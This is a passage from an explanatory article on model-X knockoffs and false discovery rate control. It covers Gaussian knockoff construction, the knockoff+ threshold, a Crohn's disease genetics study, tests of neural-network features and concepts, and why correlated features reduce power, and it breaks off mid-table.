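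Classical regression assumes a particular form for how the response depends on the features and little about the features themselves. Model-X knockoffs instead require the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features, but allow the response to depend on them in any way, including through thresholds and interactions. This approach suits problems where unlabeled data is plentiful. Geneticists have the genotypes of hundreds of thousands of people, and can study how genetic variants occur together without knowing who has the disease. An interpretability researcher can likewise record activations on as much text as she wants, but she still has to model their joint distribution well. Knockoffs made from a poor model may not keep the false discovery rate guarantee.

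The same knowledge of the features' distribution can also produce valid p-values. Candès and colleagues call this method the conditional randomization test. The researcher redraws one feature many times from its distribution given all the others, recomputes its importance each time, and counts how often a redrawn version is at least as important as the real one. In a simulation with 400 observations and 600 features, this test had somewhat more power than knockoffs, but it took about three years of computing time instead of six hours because it needs many model fits for every feature.

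### Building Gaussian knockoffs

When the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, there is an exact formula. Assume that every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and let Σ be the matrix of their covariances. The researcher chooses a diagonal matrix S with non-negative entries s₁, …, sₚ and gives the features and knockoffs the following joint covariance:

| | Features | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
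| **Features** | Σ | Σ − S |
| **Knockoffs** | Σ − S | Σ |

The two Σ blocks give the knockoffs the same variances and the same correlations with one another as the real features. The Σ − S blocks contain the covariances between features and knockoffs. Because S is zero off the diagonal, the correlation between X₁ and X̃₂ equals that between X₁ and X₂. On the diagonal, the correlation between a feature and its own knockoff is 1 − sⱼ, so a larger sⱼ makes the two easier to tell apart. Swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the matrix unchanged. Means and covariances determine a normal distribution, so this is enough for exchangeability.

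To make the knockoffs for one row x of the table, the researcher draws from a normal distribution with

mean x − xΣ⁻¹S and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

The j-th entry of xΣ⁻¹S is sⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and its best prediction from the other features, divided by the variance of the prediction error. Subtracting this entry from xⱼ removes some of what is specific to feature j and keeps what it shares with the others. The covariance term then adds just enough random noise to restore the variances and correlations. If S is zero, nothing is removed and no noise is added, so the knockoffs are exact duplicates of the original features.

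Take two features with a correlation of 0.5 and set both s₁ and s₂ to 1. The formula gives

X̃₁ = −X₁/3 + 2X₂/3 + e and X̃₂ = 2X₁/3 − X₂/3 + e

where e is a single noise term with variance 2/3 that both knockoffs share. X̃₁ then has variance 1, a correlation of zero with X₁, and a correlation of 0.5 with X₂. It is therefore a stand-in for X₁ that is related to X₂ exactly as X₁ is, without being related to X₁ itself.

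The entries of S can't be arbitrarily large, because 2Σ − S must not give any combination of features a negative variance. If the two features had a correlation of 0.9, and s₁ and s₂ were equal, neither could exceed 0.2. Each knockoff would then have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original, which reduces power.

For other distributions, researchers can draw X̃₁ from the distribution of X₁ given all other features, then X̃₂ from the distribution of X₂ given all other features and X̃₁, and so on. This always gives valid knockoffs, but the conditional distributions are usually too hard to compute. Researchers often use the Gaussian formula instead, which matches only the means and covariances.

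### Why the sign of a null feature is a fair coin

The researcher next fits a model to all 2p columns. A common choice is the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, so that most of them become exactly zero. The knockoff statistic for feature j is

Wⱼ = |coefficient of Xⱼ| − |coefficient of X̃ⱼ|

A large positive Wⱼ means that the model relied much more on the feature than on its knockoff. The statistic must be antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the columns of Xⱼ and X̃ⱼ reverses the sign of Wⱼ and leaves every other W unchanged. The lasso difference has this property because the lasso treats real and knockoff columns the same way. Similar differences in importance scores from a random forest, a neural network, or a Bayesian model with strong prior beliefs also have it. A badly chosen model reduces power, but it doesn't affect the FDR guarantee, even if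 the prior beliefs are false.

If a feature is null in the conditional sense, the sign of its W is a coin flip. We can see why by taking any set of null features and swapping each one with its knockoff.

1. By exchangeability, the joint distribution of features and knockoffs stays the same.
2. The relation to the response stays the same too. The response depends only on the real features, and a null feature makes no difference to it once the others are known. Putting the knockoff's value in place of the null feature's own value therefore changes nothing, and we can repeat this for each null feature in the set.
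3. The whole dataset, including the response, thus has the same distribution after the swap as before. The same must be true of the W's computed from it.
4. By antisymmetry, the swap reversed the signs of exactly the W's in the chosen set.

Reversing the signs of any set of null W's therefore leaves the joint distribution of all the W's unchanged. The signs of the nonzero null W's are then independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the sizes of the W's and the signs of the non-null ones.

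This avoids the problem that correlated latents cause for BH. The sizes of the W's may depend on one another in complicated ways, but the signs of the null W's are independent, so the method doesn't need to assume positive dependence between tests.

The coin flips let the researcher estimate the number of errors, which she can't observe directly. For any threshold t, a null feature is as likely to have W ≥ t as W ≤ −t. The number of features with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many null features have W ≥ t. If anything, the estimate is too high on average, because a few non-null features may also have W ≤ −t. Dividing this estimate by the number of features with W ≥ t gives an estimate of the FDP.

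### The knockoff+ threshold

Knockoff+ adds 1 to the number of negative values before dividing. At a target FDR of q, it uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

It then selects every feature with W ≥ t, or none if no t meets the condition. Suppose that twelve features have the values 3.1, 2.7, 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 0.4, −0.3, −0.6 and −1.3. It is enough to try the absolute values as thresholds:

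| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Estimated FDP without the added 1 | Knockoff+ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **1.5** | **6** | **0** | **0** | **0.17** |
| 1.3 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
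| 0.4 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

At q = 0.2, the smallest threshold that qualifies is 1.5, and six features pass. At q = 0.1, no threshold qualifies, because the estimate never falls below 0.17, so knockoff+ selects nothing. Without the added 1, the same data would give eight features at q = 0.2 and six at q = 0.1.

#### At least 1/q features or none

At q = 0.1, knockoff+ would have selected nothing however large the six top values were. The numerator is always at least 1, so selecting R features requires 1/R ≤ q, or R ≥ 1/q. If knockoff+ selects any features, it must therefore select at least five at a target of 20%, ten at 10% and twenty at 5%. Each negative value beyond the threshold raises this minimum by another 1/q, so with one such value, a target of 10% requires at least twenty selections.

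BH has no such minimum and can select a single feature if its p-value is small enough. If only six features matter, any nonempty selection by knockoff+ at 10% must include at least four null features, and usually it will select nothing. An empty result from knockoff+ is therefore weak evidence that no feature matters, especially when the researcher expects few relevant features.

#### Why the added 1 is needed

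Suppose every feature is null. The W with the largest absolute value is positive half the time. When it is positive, the estimated FDP at that threshold without the added 1 is 0/1 = 0, so the procedure selects at least one feature. Every selection is false, so the FDR is at least 50%, whatever the target. In a simulation by Barber and Candès with strongly correlated features, selection without the added 1 typically selected fewer than five features, and its FDR was 26.7% at a target of 20%. The added 1 is enough for exact FDR control at any sample size. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026) describes it as necessary in general, citing Rajchert and Keich (2023).

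The proof that it is enough starts by splitting the FDP into two factors. Let V be the number of null features among the R selected, N the number of features with W ≤ −t, and N₀ the number of null features among those N. Then

V/R = (1 + N)/R × V/(1 + N) ≤ q × V/(1 + N₀)

The first factor is at most q because of how knockoff+ chooses t, and N₀ is at most N. It remains to show that V/(1 + N₀) averages at most 1. For a fixed t, let m be the number of null features with |W| ≥ t. V is the number of heads in m fair coin flips, and N₀ is the number of tails. The average of V/(1 + N₀) is exactly 1 − 2⁻ᵐ.

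But knockoff+ chooses t from the data. As t rises from zero, features drop out one by one, starting with the smallest |W|. Each time a null feature drops out, either V or N₀ falls by one, with probabilities proportional to their current sizes. V/(1 + N₀) then stays the same on average, or falls if N₀ is already zero. Stopping as soon as the estimated FDP falls to q or below therefore can't push the average of this ratio above 1, so the FDR is at most q.

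Selection without the added 1 has a weaker guarantee, because it bounds the average of V/(R + 1/q) rather than of V/R. The two are nearly the same with hundreds of selections, but with 18 selections at q = 0.1, this bound allows roughly 0.1 × (18 + 10) = 2.8 false selections, or about 16%.

### The Crohn's disease study

Candès and colleagues applied model-X knockoffs to a genetic study of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The data, from the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, covered 377,749 single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs) in 1,917 patients and 2,996 healthy people. SNPs are positions in the DNA where people commonly differ by one letter. Each SNP has the value 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of one of its two variants that the person carries.

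People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring SNPs are often almost perfectly correlated. No method could tell which of two such SNPs matters using data from only 4,913 people. Candès and colleagues therefore grouped the SNPs into 71,145 clusters, so that representatives of different clusters had correlations of at most 0.5. They tested one representative per cluster and counted a selection as correct if any SNP in its cluster mattered.

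To choose the representatives, they picked the SNP in each cluster with the smallest marginal p-value in a random fifth of the participants. Using the response this way would normally break the exchangeability of null features and their knockoffs, so they made the knockoffs exact copies of the original features for those participants. Swapping identical copies changes nothing, so the data from these participants provide no direct evidence for a feature over its knockoff, but they still help the lasso estimate which SNPs are important.

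For the other participants, they used the Gaussian formula with a covariance matrix estimated partly from known genetic distances, and treated different chromosomes as independent. A variable with the values 0, 1 and 2 isn't Gaussian, so these knockoffs matched only the means and covariances. The simplest choice of S, which makes all entries equal, gave an average sⱼ of 0.08, so each SNP would have had a correlation of about 0.92 with its knockoff. An approximate optimisation that let the entries differ raised the average to 0.57.

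Before using the real diagnoses, Candès and colleagues tested the method on real genotypes with a simulated disease. They took chromosome 1 from 14,708 people, chose 60 SNPs at random to determine the disease, and ran the whole analysis. The FDR stayed under control at the 10% target, even when they deliberately distorted the covariance estimate. This is the best evidence that the Gaussian approximation was good enough here, because they knew which SNPs were null.

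#### Discoveries and later confirmation

With a target false discovery rate of 10%, knockoffs selected an average of 18 clusters on the real diagnoses over ten runs, each with newly drawn knockoffs. The consortium's original analysis tested one SNP at a time at roughly the same error level and made nine discoveries. The comparison slightly favours knockoffs because several of the selected clusters lie close together. Counting neighbouring clusters as one region would reduce the average to between 15 and 16.

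Candès and colleagues compared the clusters with a meta-analysis by Franke and colleagues (2010), which had about ten times as many participants. Over the ten runs, knockoffs selected 38 different clusters at least once:

| Share of runs that selected the cluster | Clusters | Matched in the meta-analysis | Close to a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 50–60% | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 30–40% | 9 | 1 | 2 |
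| 10% | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 18 clusters selected in at least half the runs, 13 had a match and five did not. In an average run, about seven of the 18 selections (around 40%) had no match. That is far more than the 10% target, but it doesn't show that the method failed. Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2017) later worked on the same data in *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models*. They warn against treating the share without a match as an estimate of the FDR, since nobody believes that the meta-analyses found every real association. They also report that a larger study from 2015 had found one of those five unmatched clusters.

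Matches are also imperfect evidence, because a match only means that two stretches of DNA overlap. Overlap is more likely when a stretch is long, and one of the 13 matched clusters contains 1,145 SNPs. Sesia and colleagues list no match in the same meta-analysis for another of the 13. The real data supports the claim that knockoffs found additional true associations but can't confirm the 10% rate. Both papers also appear to have used the threshold without the added 1, which gives a looser guarantee for a list of this length.

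The discoveries are conditional, meaning that whether a feature is null depends on the other features in the table. For example, two overlapping clusters on chromosome 1 were selected in every run. Both may contain SNPs that matter, or there may be a single important SNP between them that the study did not measure. In the second case, both clusters would be noisy measurements of the missing SNP, so both would be non-null, and knockoffs would be right to select them.

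#### A better model of the features

Sesia and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more realistic model of how SNPs occur together. Their hidden Markov model treats each chromosome as a mosaic of segments, each copied with small variations from one of 12 common patterns. The pattern at each position depends directly only on the previous one, which makes the general recipe for knockoffs computable. For each person, they drew a plausible sequence of hidden patterns given the observed SNPs, made a knockoff of that sequence, and generated new SNPs from the knockoff sequence. If the model is right, these knockoff SNPs are exactly exchangeable with the real ones, rather than only matching their means and covariances.

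With the same clusters and the same target false discovery rate, knockoffs built from a hidden Markov model made 22.8 discoveries on average over 100 runs, compared with 18 for the Gaussian version. Some of the additional clusters had matches in the 2010 meta-analysis. We can't tell from the number of discoveries which set of knockoffs was closer to valid, but the hidden Markov model makes more believable assumptions about SNPs.

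Both analyses gave somewhat different lists on each run because knockoffs are random. A researcher who draws several sets of knockoffs and keeps the one with the most appealing result loses the FDR guarantee. The two papers instead report how often each cluster was selected across runs, which is a useful informal measure of confidence. The FDR target applies only to the list from a single run, not to the combined list of 38 clusters.

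## Early tests on neural networks: input features and image concepts

In the Crohn's disease studies, the response was a person's diagnosis. A researcher studying a trained neural network can use either the label in the data or the network's own prediction as the response. Two early studies used different responses, so their discoveries mean different things.

### Replacing one part of an input

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) tested which parts of a single input, such as words in a review or patches of a photograph, affected a network's prediction.

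Ordinary knockoffs don't suit this task. Two people with the same genotype can differ in whether they have Crohn's disease, but a network always gives the same output for the same input. Changing any part of the input will usually change the output, even if only slightly. Burns and colleagues point out that the conditional null is then false for every feature. A procedure that selected every feature would have an FDR of zero but wouldn't show which ones matter most.

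They therefore tested a different null hypothesis, that the network's actual output follows the same distribution as its output when the feature is replaced with an uninformative value. The researcher chooses the distribution of these replacements, given the rest of the input. For a patch of a photograph, the replacement can be whatever background an image-filling model generates there. A feature is important only if the actual output is unusual compared with the outputs after replacement. Even a feature that the network always uses is null for an input in which its value is unremarkable.

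### An exact test and a shortcut

The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) has four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and compute a statistic t from the output, such as the score of the predicted class.
2. Replace the feature with K random draws, run the network on each, and compute the same statistic.
3. Set the p-value to (1 + the number of draws whose statistic is at least t) / (K + 1).
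4. Do this for every feature and apply BH to the p-values.

If the null is true, the real input is one more draw, so the p-value is valid for any network. The p-values for one input are not independent, though, because they all use the same t. Burns and colleagues relied on simulations to show that BH still controls the false discovery rate under this dependence, and they mention Benjamini-Yekutieli as the safe alternative.

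The IRT is slow when each replacement comes from a large generative model. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) uses a single replacement per feature and computes z, the original statistic minus the statistic after the replacement. For a null feature, z is as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher can apply the knockoff+ threshold to the z's just as to the W's. To detect effects in both directions, the researcher draws a second replacement and compares how far the original output and the first replacement's output are from the second replacement's output.

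But knockoff+ also needs the signs to be independent, and the shared t can make them dependent. If t is high, many z's are positive together. The proof for the OSFT covers only independent z's. For independent inputs with at most N features each, Burns and colleagues prove a weaker bound of N times the target. At a target of 20%, that bound reaches 100% with five features per input.

They tried both tests on artificial inputs in which each feature had a 30% chance of an unusual value, drawn around 4. One model was a neural network with 25 inputs that had learned to add up their absolute values. The other was a hand-written rule with 50 pairs of inputs, which added an amount to the output for every pair in which both absolute values were at least 3. The table gives the results of the one-sided tests at a target of 20%:

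| Inputs | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Independent | Pair rule | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |
| Correlated | Pair rule | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

About 70% of the network's inputs were null, so the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure with a 20% target should give a false discovery rate of about 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, which is close to the observed 13.9%. The one-shot feature test (OSFT) slightly exceeded its target in one setting.

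The IRT's 39.3% power on the pair rule probably comes from using too few draws. With K = 100, no p-value can be below 1/101, and BH at 20% can select features with that minimum p-value only if they make up at least about 5% of the features tested. Under the simulation's settings, their share should be almost exactly 5%, so BH would find most of the important features in some runs and none in others. With correlated inputs, ordinary values also often exceeded 3, so replacing an unusual value would often have left the pair rule's output unchanged.

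Burns and colleagues also compared their tests with popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score features but do not control an error rate. At the same FDR, the new tests had higher power in most settings, even though the older methods used the best possible cut-off.

### Photographs and film reviews

Burns and colleagues used only the OSFT on real data. They applied it to Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50 photographs, and used an image-filling model to supply the replacements. At a target FDR of 20%, the test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches and 50 of 169 automatically generated ones. With 222 patches on 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so the proven bound is no help here. The actual FDR is unknown because nobody knows which patches were truly null.

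Some selections were due to bad replacements. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship reduced the probability of the correct class from 97% to 5%, as expected. But replacing a piece of empty sky also reduced it, to 81%, because the image-filling model had painted something unrealistic there, and the test selected the sky too. The results were also somewhat sensitive to the exact position of the patches. When Burns and colleagues shifted the automatic patches by one pixel in each direction, any two versions shared about 75% of the patches selected in either.

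For text, they trained one BERT model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and another to fill in missing words. They tested 95,518 words and word pieces from 1,000 reviews at a target false discovery rate of 15%. The OSFT selected about 4% of them, including "terrible", "disappointed" and "wonderful". In one negative review it selected "terrible" and "pathetic", but not "worst" in the phrase "the worst ending in film history". The second model may well have filled the gap with "worst" again, because few other words fit. When the context makes a word easy to predict, its replacement carries the same information, so the test can't detect the word's effect.

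### Selecting image concepts with knockoffs

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, tested features inside a network instead of parts of its input. In their classifier, a neural network turns an image into a list of concept scores, and a linear model predicts the class from those scores. They trained the concept network on one part of the data and used the other to select concepts, with the class label as the response.

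They produced the concepts and their knockoffs in two ways:

- **Without concept labels.** A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. Its training pushes these numbers towards independent normal distributions, so Xu and colleagues used the Gaussian formula for the knockoffs.
- **With concept labels.** A concept bottleneck model learns to predict human annotations, such as whether a face has a beard. These scores need not be Gaussian, so Xu and colleagues squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1 and trained a neural network to generate the knockoffs.

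They then fitted a lasso to the concepts and knockoffs together and applied the knockoff+ threshold. In their analysis, a concept is null if its coefficient in the best linear prediction of the label is zero. This definition can differ from the conditional null when the relation isn't linear.

Xu and colleagues needed to know which concepts were null to measure the FDR, so they kept real features and simulated the response, as Candès and colleagues had done with real genotypes and a simulated disease. They computed concept scores for photographs from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face images, and generated labels from a few randomly chosen concepts plus noise. Over ten trials, knockoffs kept the FDR below the 10% target with both kinds of concept, and power rose as the signal became stronger. Xu and colleagues plot these results but do not list exact values. Selecting every concept with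 a nonzero lasso coefficient, without knockoffs, gave an FDR above 10% in most cases.

With real labels, the true nulls are unknown, so neither FDR nor power can be measured. Xu and colleagues predicted the digit in coloured images of handwritten numbers and the gender label in CelebA. Knockoffs selected more than 80% of the concepts. For the digits, these included some that seemed to encode colour and brightness, and Xu and colleagues call those concepts false positives.

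That label is doubtful because, as they explain, nearly every learned concept depends on the response at least a little. A "colour" score that also slightly reflects the digit's shape is a true discovery under their null hypothesis, even if it looks odd to a person.

To fix this, they changed the concepts and kept the same test. They added a penalty during training that encourages the linear model to use few concepts, and knockoffs then selected fewer of them. For the digits, the selected concepts predicted the label as well as the full set did, but for gender they began to predict less well than the full set as the penalty grew.

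They also changed each digit concept in turn, reconstructed the image, and checked whether a separately trained classifier now recognised a different digit. Changing the concepts that knockoffs selected tended to change the recognised digit more often. This is evidence that those concepts affect the digit's appearance, but it doesn't show how the original classifier used them.

### A fact about the data or about the model

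The concepts often selected for gender included "young" and "blond hair". Xu and colleagues suggest that these may matter to the model even if they seem unimportant to people. But the selection step used only the concept scores, their knockoffs and the CelebA labels, so it shows that hair colour helps to predict the label in these photographs. Testing whether the final classifier relies on hair colour would require using the classifier's output as the response.

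Suppose that a network decides whether a photograph shows a cow. Two of its internal features measure cow shape and grass, with a correlation of 0.8. The true label depends only on shape, but the network's last layer reads only grass. With plenty of data, the tests would select these features:

| Response | Marginal test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Shape and grass | Shape |
| Network's output | Shape and grass | Grass |

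The conditional tests give opposite results, and both are correct. Testing against the label is appropriate for a biologist who wants to know what distinguishes cows, while testing against the network's output is appropriate for an engineer who wants to know why the network misses a cow on a beach. The GPT-2 audit combined the label and the output, because its response variable was whether the model's output matched the right answer.

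Even when the response is the model's output, a discovery may be a feature that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They explained its predictions with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Body mass index, which the model did not use, received credit when the method filled in unknown features according to their correlations with the known ones, but not when it ignored those correlations.

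A conditional test of this model's output would correctly leave out body mass index, because the other four features determine the output exactly. But if the researcher had not recorded waist circumference, body mass index would stand in for it and count as a true discovery.

Leaving features out of the table therefore turns others into stand-ins for them, but including every feature brings back the problem that Burns and colleagues noticed. A layer's activations together usually determine the output, and nearly every one of them affects it slightly. If only 100 of 24,576 features were null, selecting all 24,576 would give a false discovery proportion of 0.4%, so the FDR guarantee would hold even though the list had not been narrowed.

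Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, tested about 20 concepts at a time against an image classifier's output. A list this short does not determine the output, so some concepts can be conditionally null. In their example, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. However, a concept can pass the test only because it is related to something missing from the list.

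The tests of Burns and colleagues avoid stand-ins by running the network on changed inputs. Replacing body mass index, for example, would not change the mortality model's output. A knockoff analysis of recorded activations never runs the network on changed inputs. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a similar limit for Shapley values, where a method with only the data and the predictions can't be true to the model in this sense.

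Chen and colleagues argue that the purpose should determine whether to share credit among correlated features or credit only those the model used. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and sharing credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40. For people refused a loan, crediting only the features the model used was better, because changing those features reduced the predicted risk of default much more.

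### Networks as scoring tools

Several papers with "knockoffs" and "neural networks" in their titles or abstracts train a network to compute the W's for a set of input variables. A discovery in these papers is about the relationship between the variables and the outcome, not about the network itself.

*DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) found that feeding features and knockoffs into a standard network often gave very low power. In a nonlinear simulation with 1,000 observations of 400 features, ten of them relevant, this approach had zero power at a target FDR of 20%. Adding a layer in which each feature competes with its knockoff for weight raised power to 100%, with an FDR of 2.2%. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) used knockoffs generated by a diffusion model to find genes involved in the response of mouse immune cells to a bacterial toxin. It used a layer similar to DeepPINK's and also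 measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input.

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to testing a network's own parts. They score each weight by the largest penalty at which it stays nonzero, and add up these scores to compare each input variable with its knockoff. They then reuse the scores to delete weights, and sometimes whole neurons. But they choose in advance what share of weights to delete, such as 30% or half, and make no knockoffs of the neurons, so any FDR control applies only to the input variables.

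Even there, the FDR could exceed the 10% target in simulations with strongly skewed variables. On breast cancer data with 30 variables, Liao and colleagues' simplest filter selected 13 at a target of 1%. Knockoff+ could not have selected any from so few variables at that target. Their filter leaves out the 1 that knockoff+ adds to its estimated count of false discoveries, so their list has only the weaker guarantee.

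## Why correlated and redundant features leave knockoffs with little power

Exact duplicates of the features are valid knockoffs, but they never lead to a discovery. The more strongly the features are correlated, the closer every valid knockoff comes to being a duplicate, and the less power the method has. In the Crohn's disease study, clustering the SNPs until no two representatives had a correlation above 0.5 kept this loss of power manageable. It may be much worse in an SAE, which has far more latents than the layer has dimensions. Knockoffs that don't match the features' distribution, the subject of *When knockoffs fail* by Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), can also break the FDR guarantee.

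### Equally correlated features

Suppose the features are Gaussian with variance 1, every pair has correlation ρ, and the researcher uses the same s for every feature. The Gaussian construction requires that no linear combination of features have negative variance under 2Σ − S. The difference between two features, X₁ − X₂, sets the limit on s. Its variance is 2(1 − ρ) under Σ, so it is 4(1 − ρ) − 2s under 2Σ − S, which is negative unless s ≤ 2(1 − ρ).

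When ρ is at most 0.5, the standard choice is s = 1, because a feature is then uncorrelated with its knockoff. When ρ is higher, the standard choice is s = 2(1 − ρ), and the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is 1 − s = 2ρ − 1.

To see what this costs, suppose the response is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with standard deviation σ, and feature j has weight β. Every other feature is as strongly correlated with Xⱼ as with X̃ⱼ, so the other features cancel out of the covariance between the response and Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ. Only sβ is left. The standard deviation of Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ is √(2s), so with n inputs this covariance is about (β/σ)√(ns/2) standard errors from zero. The table shows what that means for an effect of β = 0.2σ:

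| ρ | s | Correlation with own knockoff | Chance that the original wins, 300 inputs | Inputs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 99% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 94% | 750 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 78% | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 64% | 15,000 |

At a target FDR of 10%, knockoff+ needs more than ten positive W's beyond the threshold for every negative one, so about 91% of them have to be positive. At ρ = 0.95, even the features that matter have positive W's less often than this on average. Some may still be selected, because the features with the largest differences have positive W's more often than average.

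Much of this loss would affect any conditional test. With many features, the rest predict all but about 1 − ρ of each one's variance, and an ordinary regression can use only that remainder to estimate the feature's effect. Its test statistic is about the same number of standard errors. But the table also assumes that the researcher knows whether each effect is positive or negative. With knockoffs, the sign has to be estimated from the data, and the standard choice of s can make that impossible.

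### When knockoffs can stand in for the features

Most early work on knockoffs made s as large as possible, to minimise the average absolute correlation between features and their knockoffs. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (Spector and Janson, 2020) showed that this can remove nearly all power.

The trouble comes from pushing s to its limit, where some combination of features and knockoffs has zero variance, so an exact equation links them. With equally correlated features and ρ of at least 0.5, the sum Xⱼ + X̃ⱼ is the same for every j. In the earlier example with two features and ρ = 0.5, adding either feature to its knockoff gives 2X₁/3 + 2X₂/3 + e.

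Now suppose the response is X₁ − X₂ plus noise. Since X₁ + X̃₁ = X₂ + X̃₂, the difference X₁ − X₂ equals X̃₂ − X̃₁. A model that uses only the two knockoffs therefore fits exactly as well as the correct one, with coefficients of the same size. The lasso cannot distinguish between the two models, even with more data. The W's of both features will be large in magnitude but as likely to be negative as positive. Large negative values also raise the estimated number of false selections, which can prevent other features from being selected.

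Spector and Janson prove a general version that doesn't require Gaussian features or a linear response. In this version, the response depends on a set of features through a function g, and another function g* gives the same value when applied to the features' knockoffs. In the example, g is the first feature minus the second, and g* is the second minus the first. In a second, hypothetical dataset, the response depends on the real features through g* instead.

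If we swap the features in the set with their knockoffs in the first dataset, exchangeability leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. The response, which was g of the real features, is now g* of the columns in their place, so the swapped data has the same distribution as the second dataset. The swap also reverses the signs of the W's for the features in the set. For each of these features, the probabilities of a positive W in the first and second datasets therefore add up to at most 1.

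No importance measure, whether from a lasso or a neural network, can do better than chance both when g is true and when g* is true. One that favours g will do worse than chance when g* is true. For example, a lasso restricted to positive coefficients could find X₁, but it would attribute the negative effect of X₂ to the knockoff of X₂.

With hundreds of features, there are many subsets whose coefficients nearly cancel. Spector and Janson prove that average power tends to zero as the numbers of features and observations grow, if the coefficients are drawn at random around zero, ρ is at least 0.5, and the target FDR is at most 10%. This holds for every statistic that treats all features alike, as long as the number of observations grows more slowly than the square of the number of features. Stronger effects or less noise don't change the result. Real features are never exactly equally correlated,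 but they are also hard to tell from their knockoffs when the equation holds only approximately.

### Making features harder to reconstruct

The alternative is to choose knockoffs so that nobody can predict a feature well from the other features and all the knockoffs together. Spector and Janson propose two criteria:

- **Minimum variance-based reconstructability (MVR).** For each feature, take the variance that remains once the other features and all the knockoffs are known. MVR minimises the sum of the inverses of these variances, so a single feature that is almost fully predictable incurs a very large penalty.
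- **Maximum entropy (ME).** This makes the joint distribution of features and knockoffs as spread out as possible, which is the same as minimising the mutual information between them.

In the equally correlated case, the joint covariance matrix has about p eigenvalues equal to s and about p equal to 2(1 − ρ) − s. MVR minimises the sum of their inverses, and ME maximises the sum of their logarithms. With many features, both criteria make the two values nearly equal, so s is close to 1 − ρ, half its maximum. At ρ = 0.95, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is then about 0.95, compared with 0.90 at the maximum s. These knockoffs give more power even though they are more like the original features.

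Spector and Janson's simulations support this. Most used 500 features, 50 of which mattered, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The new knockoffs usually had more power than the correlation-minimising ones when features were strongly correlated, in some cases by nearly 100 percentage points. With a yes-or-no response, 750 observations and ρ = 0.4, they more than doubled the power of one common statistic, even though no exact equation exists at that correlation. Reducing the standard s by 1%, which removes the exact equation, helped but did not close the gap. The advantage also appeared with nonlinear responses and random forests, and shrank as correlations weakened. The few exceptions included some non-Gaussian features with an exact knockoff sampler, where the new criteria lowered the power of statistics based on ridge regression.

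MVR can't add information that the features lack. Spector and Janson prove that, with least-squares coefficients, its power approaches 1 when observations greatly outnumber features. This holds only if the variance of every combination of the features stays above some fixed minimum, and redundant features violate that condition.

### Fixed designs in which no knockoffs work

Fixed-X knockoffs, the original version for linear models, have little power in some cases no matter how the knockoffs are chosen. Li and Fithian (2021) show in *Whiteout* that the method is equivalent to one without synthetic features. In that version, the researcher adds random noise to the ordinary regression coefficients, chosen to make their errors uncorrelated, and the signs of the noisy coefficients serve as the coin flips. If the original errors have a strong component in common, removing the correlation takes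 so much noise that the signs become almost random.

This happens when an experiment compares many treatments with one control group. If the control group's average happens to be too low, it raises all the estimated effects together. Li and Fithian consider a million treatments whose estimated effects have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, where each real effect is 5.25 standard errors. Their simulated bound implies that, at a target of 5%, even a researcher who knew the true effects could expect at most 84 discoveries with knockoffs. If every treatment had such an effect, Bonferroni would find roughly 400,000.

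They also simulated regressions with 3,000 observations of 1,000 features, 30 of which mattered. In one setting, the estimated coefficients had a positive correlation of about 0.2 with one another. In the other, the features themselves did. The table gives the power at a target of 10%:

| Positive correlation between | Knockoffs | Knockoffs with ideal W's | BH | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
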